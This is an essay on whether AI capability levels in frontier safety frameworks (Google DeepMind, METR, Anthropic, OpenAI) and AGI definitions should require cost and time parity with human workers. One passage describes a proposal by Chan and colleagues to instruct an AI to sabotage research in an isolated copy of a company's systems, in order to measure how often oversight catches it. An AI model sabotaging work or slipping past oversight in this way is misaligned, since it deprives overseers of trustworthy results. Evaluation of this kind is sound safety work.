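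Google DeepMind also recommends tighter security for the automation level (level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND) than for the acceleration level (level 3). It reasons that someone with unrestricted access to a model at the automation level and enough computing power could quickly build much more powerful ones.

The word "any" most naturally means whichever team a tester picks, so the agents would have to replace even the team whose work is hardest to automate. It could also mean at least one team, in which case agents could reach the level much sooner.

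### What the cost clause leaves open

The framework's glossary defines neither "all-inclusive" nor "approximately comparable". The requirement of full automation partly settles which costs to count, because agents haven't fully automated work that a researcher still has to check or repair, whatever the researcher's time costs. The remaining possible costs are run costs, retries, set-up and losses from undetected failures. The cost of having one model check another's work belongs in the run cost.

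The largest open item is probably the computing power for experiments, which both people and agents need. Experiments made up most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs. Suppose a research team costs $10 million a year in pay and overheads and uses $90 million of computing, and agents could do its work for $30 million in model costs.

| What the tester counts | Research team | Agents | Agents' cost relative to the team's |
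|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and overheads against the model bill | $10 million | $30 million | 3 times |
| The same, plus equal spending on experiments | $100 million | $120 million | 1.2 times |
| The same, if agents need 50% more experiments | $100 million | $165 million | 1.65 times |

"All-inclusive" suggests counting the cost of experiments, which makes it much easier for expensive agents to pass. It also means that wasted experiments add to a model's total cost.

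Google also has to choose a price for its own model. The $30 million might be what a customer would pay at list prices. If Google instead counted only its cost of supplying the tokens, and that were a third as much, the agents would cost $10 million, the same as the team. Google could also count what the chips would have earned in other uses, which could be more than either figure when chips are scarce.

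Google DeepMind gives no number for "approximately comparable". A ratio of 1.2 would probably pass and a ratio of ten would probably fail, but testers could reasonably disagree about a ratio of three. Taken literally, the phrase also excludes agents that cost far less than people, but Google DeepMind presumably means it as an upper limit.

The clause doesn't mention time. If agents took three years to do what a team does in one, at the same total cost, a tester would have to decide whether that counted as doing the team's work.

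### How Google assesses its ML R&D levels

Before a new frontier model's first external release, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds set a little below each of its levels. For dangers such as cyberattacks, it has to test cautiously, because outsiders may try harder than its own evaluators to draw out a capability. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, so for those levels it also allows evidence about its own progress. Such evidence suits a level that mentions cost, since Google has payroll and computing records that an outside tester would lack.

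The October finding of no significant speed-up comes from the latest of these assessments, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that Google surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and measured how many code changes it delegated entirely to agents. That share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and the other 88% still needed a person. Google's Argon model solved about half the tasks in an internal test. Google also tracks its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, which is about 30% faster but not a statistically significant difference. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributes to extra investment and computing power.

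Most of this evidence concerns the acceleration level, and none of it compares the cost of agents with the cost of a research team. Google doesn't need that comparison yet, because people still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs go wrong. The agents therefore fall short of full automation whatever they cost. The cost clause will affect whether a model reaches that level only once the model can do all of those tasks.

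Google DeepMind may already have some evidence for a cost comparison. Vihan Jain, who leads its work on self-improvement, wrote on X that the process "shifts into a new gear" when the team that refines a model after its main training asks for a quota of Argon's time instead of raw chips. A team that makes this trade values Argon's work more than the experiments it could have run on the same chips.

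Google lists the levels that it cannot rule out its model approaching without mitigations. The blogger thezvi quotes this list in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons information and a lower-tier level for stealth, but neither ML R&D level. Thezvi also says that companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then form an overall judgement, which works only where the safety culture is strong. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Leaving the cost clause undefined gives the company one more thing to judge for itself.

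The outcome may also change quickly. If a formal assessment confirmed Koray Kavukcuoglu's November remarks about self-improvement, which Mathur reported, it would count towards the acceleration level, but it would provide little evidence about whether agents can replace a team at a comparable cost.

### METR's cyber tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical AI developer that has to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. One risk tier covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at a cost similar to or lower than that of employing human cybersecurity experts. Unlike Google's clause, this tier explicitly includes agents that cost less than the human experts.

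METR's test for this tier requires the model to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take the median human expert eight hours, but it omits the cost condition. If an expert charges $100 an hour, such a challenge costs $800 to solve by hand. An agent that costs $600 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs about $1,200 per solved challenge, assuming that its failures are independent. It would pass the test without meeting the definition. At that success rate, the agent would satisfy both only if each attempt cost at most about $400.

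METR has dropped cost from its AI research tier. In an early draft of the framework, from spring 2025, a model could reach this tier either by roughly doubling the rate at which effective computing power grows or by replacing entry-level machine-learning researchers "at a fraction of human labor costs". The second condition was stricter than cost parity, since an agent that cost 90% of a researcher's pay would hardly qualify.

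In the August 2025 draft, a model reaches the tier if it completes, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it makes researchers more than twice as fast. In November, METR added a second cyber tier for multi-day attack campaigns, which it tests with 40-hour challenges and which has no cost clause. The newer wording is easier to test because an evaluator needs only the tasks and an estimate of how long they take people, not wages or the cost of running the AI.

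Existing cyber tests limit spending, though not to test for cost parity. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that Lyptus Research conducted with ten professional security experts. With a budget of two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex solved half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. Even if every token cost $20 per million, the price of Opus 5.5's output, an attempt would cost at most $40 and a solved task about $80. An expert paid more than $27 an hour would cost more than that for three hours of work. The agents therefore very probably met METR's cost condition on tasks of this length, at least for model usage.

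The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and requires 80% success. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it fixed the budget to make results comparable over time and that this understates what the best models can do. At the same $20 per million tokens, the budget costs at most $50. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks. An expert paid $100 an hour would charge about $27 for a task of that length, so the AI could cost nearly twice as much. For an eight-hour task, the expert would charge $800, which is 16 times the maximum token cost.

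A test of METR's full definition would need a budget that grows with the length of the task. The most an attempt could cost is:

human price of the task × chance that an attempt succeeds

At 80% success, this allows about $21 for the 16-minute task and $640 for the eight-hour one. Review would add little cost, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. A failed attempt could also alert the target.

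### Definitions that require cheaper work

The best-known definition that mentions cost comes from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

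The definition from Grace and colleagues requires machines to beat people on both quality and price, not just match them. The word "unaided" also rules out human review, much as full automation does in Google's wording. The definition served as a survey question and would be very hard to use as a test, because a tester would have to cover every task, and the machines would fail if people did even one more cheaply. It also doesn't specify whose wage to use, although a worker in a low-wage country sets a much lower price to beat.

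The same survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap shows how sensitive answers are to the rest of the wording, because both definitions have the same cost condition and differ mainly in whether they refer to tasks or occupations.

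The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set numerical thresholds for both cost and speed in the forecasts it published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. To count as a "superhuman coder", an AI system must be efficient enough that an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

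To meet the milestone, a company with 200 research engineers that spends $2 billion a year on computing would need to run 6,000 agents for $100 million, or about $16,700 per agent per year. Since each agent does the work of 30 top engineers, a year of one engineer's coding would cost about $560, or $5,600 if the computing budget were ten times larger. Meeting the milestone therefore requires coding that is far cheaper than cost parity requires, though the exact multiple depends on how much computing the company has.

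These conditions are easier to check than Google's. A tester can count agents, time them on tasks and read the computing share from the company's records, without putting a price on a chip. It is still difficult to establish that the code is as good as the best engineer's without adding people to review it.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model built around an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. That short definition doesn't include the compute share or speed multiple required of a superhuman coder, so an AI system could be an automated coder well before it was a superhuman one.

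### AI research thresholds without a cost clause

Other developers have levels similar to Google's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that publish safety policies with capability thresholds, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares the AI research thresholds in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2025, with Google's and METR's.

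| Threshold | What the tester compares the model with | Speed requirement | Cost requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google automation level 1 | Any Google team improving AI capabilities | none | approximately comparable |
| Google acceleration level 1 | The historical rate of AI progress | substantially faster | none |
| METR AI research tier (August 2025) | Experts on projects of eight hours or more, or researchers without the model | more than 2 times, for the comparison with researchers | none |
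| Anthropic AI R&D-4 | An entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely | none | none |
| Anthropic AI R&D-5 | Average growth in effective computing, 2018–2024 | two years' growth in one | none |
| OpenAI High | A mid-career research engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher | none | none |
| OpenAI Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or OpenAI's progress in 2024 | 5 times, for the comparison with 2024 | none |

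Anthropic's AI R&D-4 has no cost clause, so a tester would need to collect the tasks of an entry-level researcher and check whether the model can do all of them, without considering the researcher's salary. For OpenAI's High threshold, a tester would need to estimate how much more OpenAI's researchers achieve with the model than they did in 2024. A model could reach that threshold even if it cost more than the assistant it stands in for.

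The speed criteria in these thresholds mostly measure how fast a whole company or field progresses, rather than whether an agent finishes a single piece of work as quickly as a human. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, is met if a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the pace holds for several months. A company could achieve that by running thousands of slow agents in parallel, even if no single agent finished a task sooner than a researcher would.

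It is also hard to tell how much of a faster pace is due to AI. Google's index rose faster after April, but the company's computing budget grew too. Anthropic's AI R&D-5 has the clearest figure. Anthropic estimates in its policy that effective computing grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of growth in a single year would be roughly 1,000-fold. A tester could measure that growth without knowing what caused it.

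### Definitions of AGI without a cost clause

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The word "economically" describes the work, and the definition sets no limit on what the systems may cost. An agent that wrote better legal briefs than lawyers would outperform them under this definition even if it cost five times their fees. To apply the definition, a tester would also have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages.

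Morris and colleagues' capability scale doesn't require use in the economy. One of their six principles is to focus on potential rather than deployment, so a system reaches a level if it demonstrably can do the required tasks at a given standard, even if nobody uses it. They argue that requiring deployment would make the result depend on laws and public attitudes, and could create ethical and safety problems if a developer had to release a system to measure it. They make a related criticism of OpenAI's charter, noting that a system may be capable of valuable work that it never does for legal or social reasons.

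Morris and colleagues' levels have no cost or time condition. A "Competent" system has to match the median skilled adult, so an agent that spent $5,000 on a report worth $400 could qualify. Their principle of judging a system's potential rather than its deployment doesn't itself rule out a cost condition, because an evaluator can record what a system spends on a set of tasks without deploying it. Grace and colleagues combine a cost condition with an instruction to think about feasibility.

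*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) includes speed in its scoring. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. One of the ten is speed at simple mental tasks, such as reading, basic arithmetic and reacting to a signal. GPT-5 scored 3 of the 10 available points for speed.

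These tests are short and involve no review or rework, so an AI could score full marks for speed and still take longer than a person to deliver a finished report. It could also fail the reaction-time test but write the report in minutes. Speed is only a tenth of the total score, so an AI with no points for it could still score 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave cost out of their definition of AGI and put it in a separate category, "Replacement AI". Such an AI does almost all tasks more effectively and more affordably than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete.

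## Should a level require economic parity?

*A Definition of AGI* distinguishes AGI from Replacement AI and states that it concerns human-level AI, not economically valuable AI. The opposite position is a parity rule, which requires an agent to match people on total cost and total time as well as quality to reach a level.

### Levels as forecasts about jobs

The case for a parity rule starts with how people use levels. When a company announces that its agent does accounting at a professional standard, many listeners want to know whether firms will employ fewer accountants. Linking AI to employment is an old idea. Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI, according to the research institute MIRI. Aguilera Briones says the best defence of economic definitions is that they measure what society cares about, which is AI's effect on work.

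Employers decide whether to replace people by looking at total cost. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) therefore models both the share of tasks that AI can technically do and the cost of replacing a unit of labour, including monitoring, maintenance and integration. If an agent could do 60% of an office's tasks but was cheaper than the staff on only 15% of all tasks, it would score 60% on a quality test, but a cost-conscious employer would automate only 15%.

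However, employers don't always insist on equal quality. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) describes a hypothetical AI that replaces all hairdressers by offering slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts. A rule requiring equal quality would miss this job loss. METR adds that the effect of AGI on jobs and wages depends on adoption rates, regulation and how fast capabilities advance. Including cost makes a level more useful for forecasting employment, but a forecast must also account for these other factors.

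### Buying a higher score

If evaluators set no budget, a developer can raise a score by spending more on each task. Ord estimated how much of the improvement in early reasoning models came from this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, he attributed 15 of the 24 percentage points gained to extra computing per question and the other 9 to better training. On a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, he attributed 45 of 49 points to extra computing. The split is uncertain because Ord fitted straight lines to scores that can't go above 100%.

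Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, warn that benchmarks may give a "warped picture" of how much practical capability a dollar buys. Suppose one model passes 60% of a test's tasks at $2 each and another passes 65% at $200 each. If the level requires 65%, only the second model reaches it, but the first might also have reached it if its developer had spent $200 per task.

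A high bill doesn't always mean that the developer spent extra to raise the score. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a reply to Ord, points out that agents also cost more because they now do longer tasks, for which people charge more too. A $50 run on a task that costs $5,000 by hand costs 1% of the human price, while a $2 run on a $20 task costs 10%. Cost relative to the human price therefore matters more than the size of the bill.

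### Charging for the people an agent still needs

A level that requires independence from people should include the cost of any people the agent still needs. In the model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, checking costs more when feedback is slow. An agent might design a drainage system for a few dollars, but checking the design could be expensive if its faults appear only in the next heavy storm.

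Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the human contribution by giving the same tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. If the people in the mixed teams mostly oversee the AI and those teams do best, human oversight is still improving the work.

The cost of human oversight matters mainly for levels that allow some human help, where "needs an approver" could mean one minute of someone's time or a whole day.

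These arguments are good reasons for evaluators to publish costs. They are weaker reasons to require that an agent's costs match a person's before it counts as having reached a level, and most of the objections are to that requirement.

### The same agent in another country or year

An agent that does a task for $10 has cost parity where a person charges $30 but not where a person charges $6. The same agent could also gain or lose cost parity next year. Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can replace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, or it can match human thinking in areas where people aren't paid for it.

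Agents may also lower wages. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economic model in which AGI can do any task if it has enough computing, and wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate people's work. The ratio of human to agent cost would then approach one no matter how expensive the agents were, so we could learn very little about the agents from cost parity.

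Adjustable prices also give companies more control over the test result. Aguilera Briones notes that the same firm can benefit from postponing AGI when it wants to avoid regulation and from announcing it when it wants to raise money. The firm could assume a low human wage to postpone AGI and a high one to announce it.

Evaluators can answer much of this by fixing the occupation, country, wage and year before the test, as economists do when they compare prices in constant dollars. If the reference wage stays at its 2026 level, later changes in pay can't reverse the result. Someone still has to choose the wage, and it should not be the developer, but a quality test also requires choosing whom to compare the agent with. Fixing the wage doesn't answer the objection that cost isn't a measure of ability, so a level meant to measure only ability should leave cost out.

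### Dangerous abilities at any price

The objection to requiring economic parity is much stronger for levels that warn of danger. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it at human cost. It considers human cost the relevant standard for jobs and economic growth, but not for whether an AI could acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how somebody could use 100,000 times the usual computing on a few important tasks and get the performance of a much more powerful model. Google DeepMind tries to account for such efforts by giving models suitable tools and computing in its early warning tests.

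A criminal who expects to make $10 million from an attack might pay $100,000 for an agent to carry it out, even if a human hacker would charge $20,000. The hacker might also refuse the job, and wages are a poor basis for comparison when most qualified people won't do the work at any price.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes safety thresholds as "if-then" triggers, under which a company must consider stronger safeguards if its model has a certain capability. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says these triggers are especially valuable for harms that could be sudden or irreversible and come with little warning. Waiting for cost parity would leave less time to prepare safeguards. If an agent costs ten times as much as a person and its price falls fivefold a year, the delay is about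 17 months.

The best argument for considering cost is that it affects who can use a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum says developers focus particularly on whether AI gives less-resourced actors abilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before. Few small groups could afford an attack that requires $50 million of computing. This is a good reason to compare the cost with the attacker's likely budget, but not with an expert's salary. A limit based on that budget can also become outdated quickly as costs fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, more developers can soon build a model that only one could afford at first.

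Forethought suggests that if the first human-level AI costs more than human labour, researchers could have time to study it and show it to world leaders before it transforms society. But they can use that time only if the developer reports the capability when it first appears, so a safety threshold should not depend on cost parity with people.

### Losses that appear only after deployment

An organisation may not discover an agent's failures for months. Aguilera Briones notes that even whether a system could feasibly do the work is hard to determine without deploying it. Morris and colleagues don't want a level to depend on deployment. A strict parity rule could therefore leave evaluators with no way to certify an agent before its release.

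Evaluators can estimate part of this cost in advance. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI to sabotage research in an isolated copy of a company's systems and measuring how often the company's oversight catches it. The same method would work for ordinary mistakes. Suppose evaluators plant 100 serious errors and reviewers catch 90. If 5% of the agent's normal results contain a serious error, reviewers would miss serious errors in about 0.5% of results. With only 100 planted errors, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.3% to 0.9%, even if the 5% is exact.

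After release, Chan and colleagues would track how many AI outputs have defects, grouped by how much oversight each received. Neither method would reveal much about a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tasks. A sensible level test would report both the cost excluding undetected failures and the break-even loss. A brochure designer and a tax adviser could then use the same test to reach different decisions.

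### People make mistakes too

Counting the cost of review and mistakes only for the agent makes it look worse than it is. Chan and colleagues think that more capable AI systems could make fewer errors than people, though they also give reasons to expect more errors. An agent's work could also be easier to audit than a person's, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff.

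A parity rule can avoid lopsided accounting by counting the cost of review and mistakes for people as well as agents. It is harder to decide which human to compare the agent with. A manager may spend an hour reviewing a new accountant's report but only ten minutes on one from a trusted colleague of 15 years. An agent that changes every few months has to earn that trust repeatedly. Comparing the agent with the new accountant treats it as a recent hire, while comparing it with the veteran also counts the value of a long record. Either comparison is fair if the evaluators say which one they chose.

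### Scarce computing and comparative advantage

Some economists' arguments suggest that people could keep their jobs even if agents were better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the blogger Noah Smith says this is possible if limits on computing, energy or land restrict the total amount of AI. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a scarce resource is best used where it is most valuable, even if it could also do other work well.

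Suppose agents can produce either 100 improvements to chip designs or ten tax returns with an hour of computing. An accountant can produce one improvement or two returns an hour, so the agents are better at both. If an improvement sells for $20 and a tax return for $30, an hour of computing earns $2,000 from chip designs but only $300 from tax returns. As long as there isn't enough computing to meet the demand for chip designs, nobody will use it for tax returns, and the accountant can earn $60 an hour preparing them.

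Smith's critics doubt that these jobs would pay well. In response to a similar argument, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that the principle does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that the market wage for much human work could fall below subsistence. In the example, if computing became so plentiful that a design improvement sold for 20 cents, an hour of computing would earn $20 from chip designs. Using agents for tax returns would then be worthwhile at any price above $2 each. The accountant would still have a comparative advantage in tax returns, but would earn about $4 an hour.

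*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* answers Smith by arguing that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions for which economists developed it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* agrees with Smith and expects demand for computing to grow faster than its unit cost falls, keeping it scarce. The disagreement is largely about how scarce computing will be, and a test of an agent's abilities can't settle it.

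Smith's argument partly supports including cost in level tests. When computing is scarce, its market price should rise towards the $2,000 an hour that chip designers would pay, so an agent's tax return would cost about $200. A quality test would indicate that the agent can replace the accountant, but a cost test would correctly indicate that it won't. Cost tests can also mislead if a provider keeps its list price low and rations access. An agent might then have cost parity in a test of 200 tasks, even though no customer could buy enough computing for 200,000.

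### An agent that costs more but works faster

Suppose a person takes eight hours to write a report, at a cost of $400. An agent produces a report of equal quality in 24 minutes for $2,000, including all review and expected losses. The agent is 20 times as fast but costs five times as much, so it has quality and time parity but fails the parity rule because of its cost.

The agent saves 7.6 hours for an extra $1,600, so it is worth using if each hour of delay costs more than about $211. A factory that loses $5,000 for every hour its production line is stopped would pay the extra for a repair plan, but a manager who needs a monthly summary by Friday would not. If five people could split the report, they would finish it in 1.6 hours for the same $400. The agent would then save only 1.2 hours, and each hour of delay would have to cost more than about $1,330 to justify using it.

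Some work can't be finished sooner by splitting it among more people. Suppose an AI company has 20 research projects that must be done one after another, and each takes a human team a month and costs $100,000. People would need 20 months and $2 million, while the agents would need one month and $10 million. A company competing to build the best model would probably pay the extra $8 million to finish 19 months earlier. Under the parity rule, the level wouldn't change even though AI research had sped up dramatically. Google DeepMind's acceleration level would reflect the speedup, but only after it had happened.

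This agent shouldn't count as a general replacement for the people who write such reports, since most employers would keep those workers. But it should count as meeting a threshold about fast AI progress. A level test should report time and cost separately so that readers can reach both conclusions, which a single pass or fail result wouldn't allow.

### A cheap agent that needs an expert reader

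Another agent writes the same report in ten minutes for $1, but an expert who earns $100 an hour has to spend three hours reading it. One report in ten fails, and the original analyst redoes it by hand. The average cost is $341, which includes $1 for the run, $300 for the expert and $40 for redone work. The average time is just under four hours.

This agent has cost and time parity. If the finished reports are as good as the analyst's, it passes the parity rule, yet it can't be trusted with any report on its own. Evaluators who used the rule to measure independence would wrongly conclude that the agent can work alone. They also need to measure the expert's reading time carefully, because four hours of reading would raise the cost to $441 and the agent would no longer pass.

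At a firm that produces 100 reports a day, the agent would reduce the number of analysts needed from 100 to ten, but the firm would need 37 or 38 experts working eight-hour days. If experts were in short supply, demand from many firms using the agent could push up their pay. The agent would lose cost parity if that pay rose above about $120 an hour. Parity measured in a small trial may therefore not last once adoption spreads.

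The agent should pass if the level is used for a forecast about analysts' jobs, with a note about the supply of experts, but it should fail a level that claims independence from people, no matter what the reading costs.

### Reporting two dates

Evaluators could report both when an agent first reaches the quality standard at any cost and when it reaches parity, rather than choosing one rule. This follows AI Impacts' distinction between human-level AI at any cost and at human cost. In practice, "any cost" means the largest budget the evaluators tried, so they should publish that budget.

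The interval between the dates depends on which costs are falling. Suppose a human does a task for $400, and an agent does it for $700 in run costs and $300 in review. Run costs have to fall to $100 for cost parity, which takes about 14 months if they fall fivefold a year and about ten months if they fall tenfold. If review costs $450, the agent won't reach cost parity until review gets cheaper, however far run costs fall.

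The interval is hard to forecast. Epoch AI warns that the fall in prices might slow, because very small models may never become strong general agents and models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall by testing what such models do best. AI Impacts adds that the first systems could be much slower than people, which makes the interval even harder to forecast.

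Reporting one date for when an agent meets the quality standard and another for when it reaches economic parity makes it harder for a company to present an expensive demonstration as the arrival of cheap labour, while still giving an early warning. It also costs little extra, since evaluators can repeat the cost calculation as prices change once the agent has met the quality standard. But they have to measure review and redone work again whenever the agent changes.

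### Setting a budget cap

Evaluators could instead limit what an agent may spend. The argument in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* supports setting the limit as a share of the human price, so that longer tasks get larger budgets. A 10% limit would allow $40 for the $400 report and $500 for a $5,000 project.

Capping run costs at 100% of the human price is too loose for cost parity because it leaves no money for review. For the cheap agent in the second test case, the expert's reading and the redone work cost 85% of the human price, so the run can cost at most 15%. A cap makes scores comparable and is simple to enforce. But a capped test doesn't show what a model could do with more money, so it is unsuitable as the only test of a dangerous capability.

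### Publishing the cost–quality curve

Testing an agent at several budgets avoids having to choose one cap. The table shows the share of tasks that two imaginary models complete to a professional standard.

| Spending, as a share of the human price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 15% |
| 10% | 55% | 45% |
| 100% | 58% | 65% |
| 1,000% | 59% | 80% |

If the pass mark is 50%, Model A reaches the level at a tenth of the human price, and Model B costs more to get there. If the mark is 60%, Model A never reaches it, but Model B does once a run costs about as much as a person would charge. A company buying agents for routine work would probably prefer Model A. A safety team would worry more about Model B, because it keeps improving with more spending.

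The curve also shows at what price a new model improves on earlier ones. A model that scores higher at 10% of the human price does more useful work for the same money. If it scores higher only at 1,000%, the better result costs ten times the human price, and most employers won't pay that.

Curves are expensive to produce, since evaluators have to run the tasks and time the reviewers at each budget. They may also overstate how well agents would do on ordinary work, because benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks. A commenter on *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that agents' costs may rise faster than task length when a task isn't fully specified, because an agent without the right context explores many wrong approaches. A curve also doesn't show whether a system has reached a level, so somebody still has to choose a budget and a pass mark.

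### Different rules for jobs and for safety

Evaluators could also require cost and time parity for levels about the labour market but not for safety thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) supports this division in general terms, advising decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications rather than as a single threshold. An expensive agent could reach a labour-market level that ignores cost, which might lead a government to prepare for layoffs that don't come for years. If a safety threshold requires parity, the same agent might not cross it until its costs fall, which could leave the company without safeguards when somebody misuses the model.

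The division is the best of the four designs for deciding when a level has been reached, and it works well with the others. Labour-market levels would use the parity date and a fixed reference wage, while safety thresholds would use the date the level is reached regardless of cost. The curve would show the gap between the two dates.

AI research does not fit neatly into either category. AI Impacts considers human cost the relevant standard for an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better ones) that grows out of legitimate AI development. This supports the cost clause in Google DeepMind's automation level, because replacing researchers with agents that cost ten times as much might not speed up a company's work. But Google also ties its strictest recommendation for preventing theft of the model to that level. A government with plenty of money and few AI researchers might pay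 ten times a researcher's salary for an agent that can do the job. Google should therefore apply that recommendation once agents can do the research at any cost, even if it would not yet replace its own staff with them.
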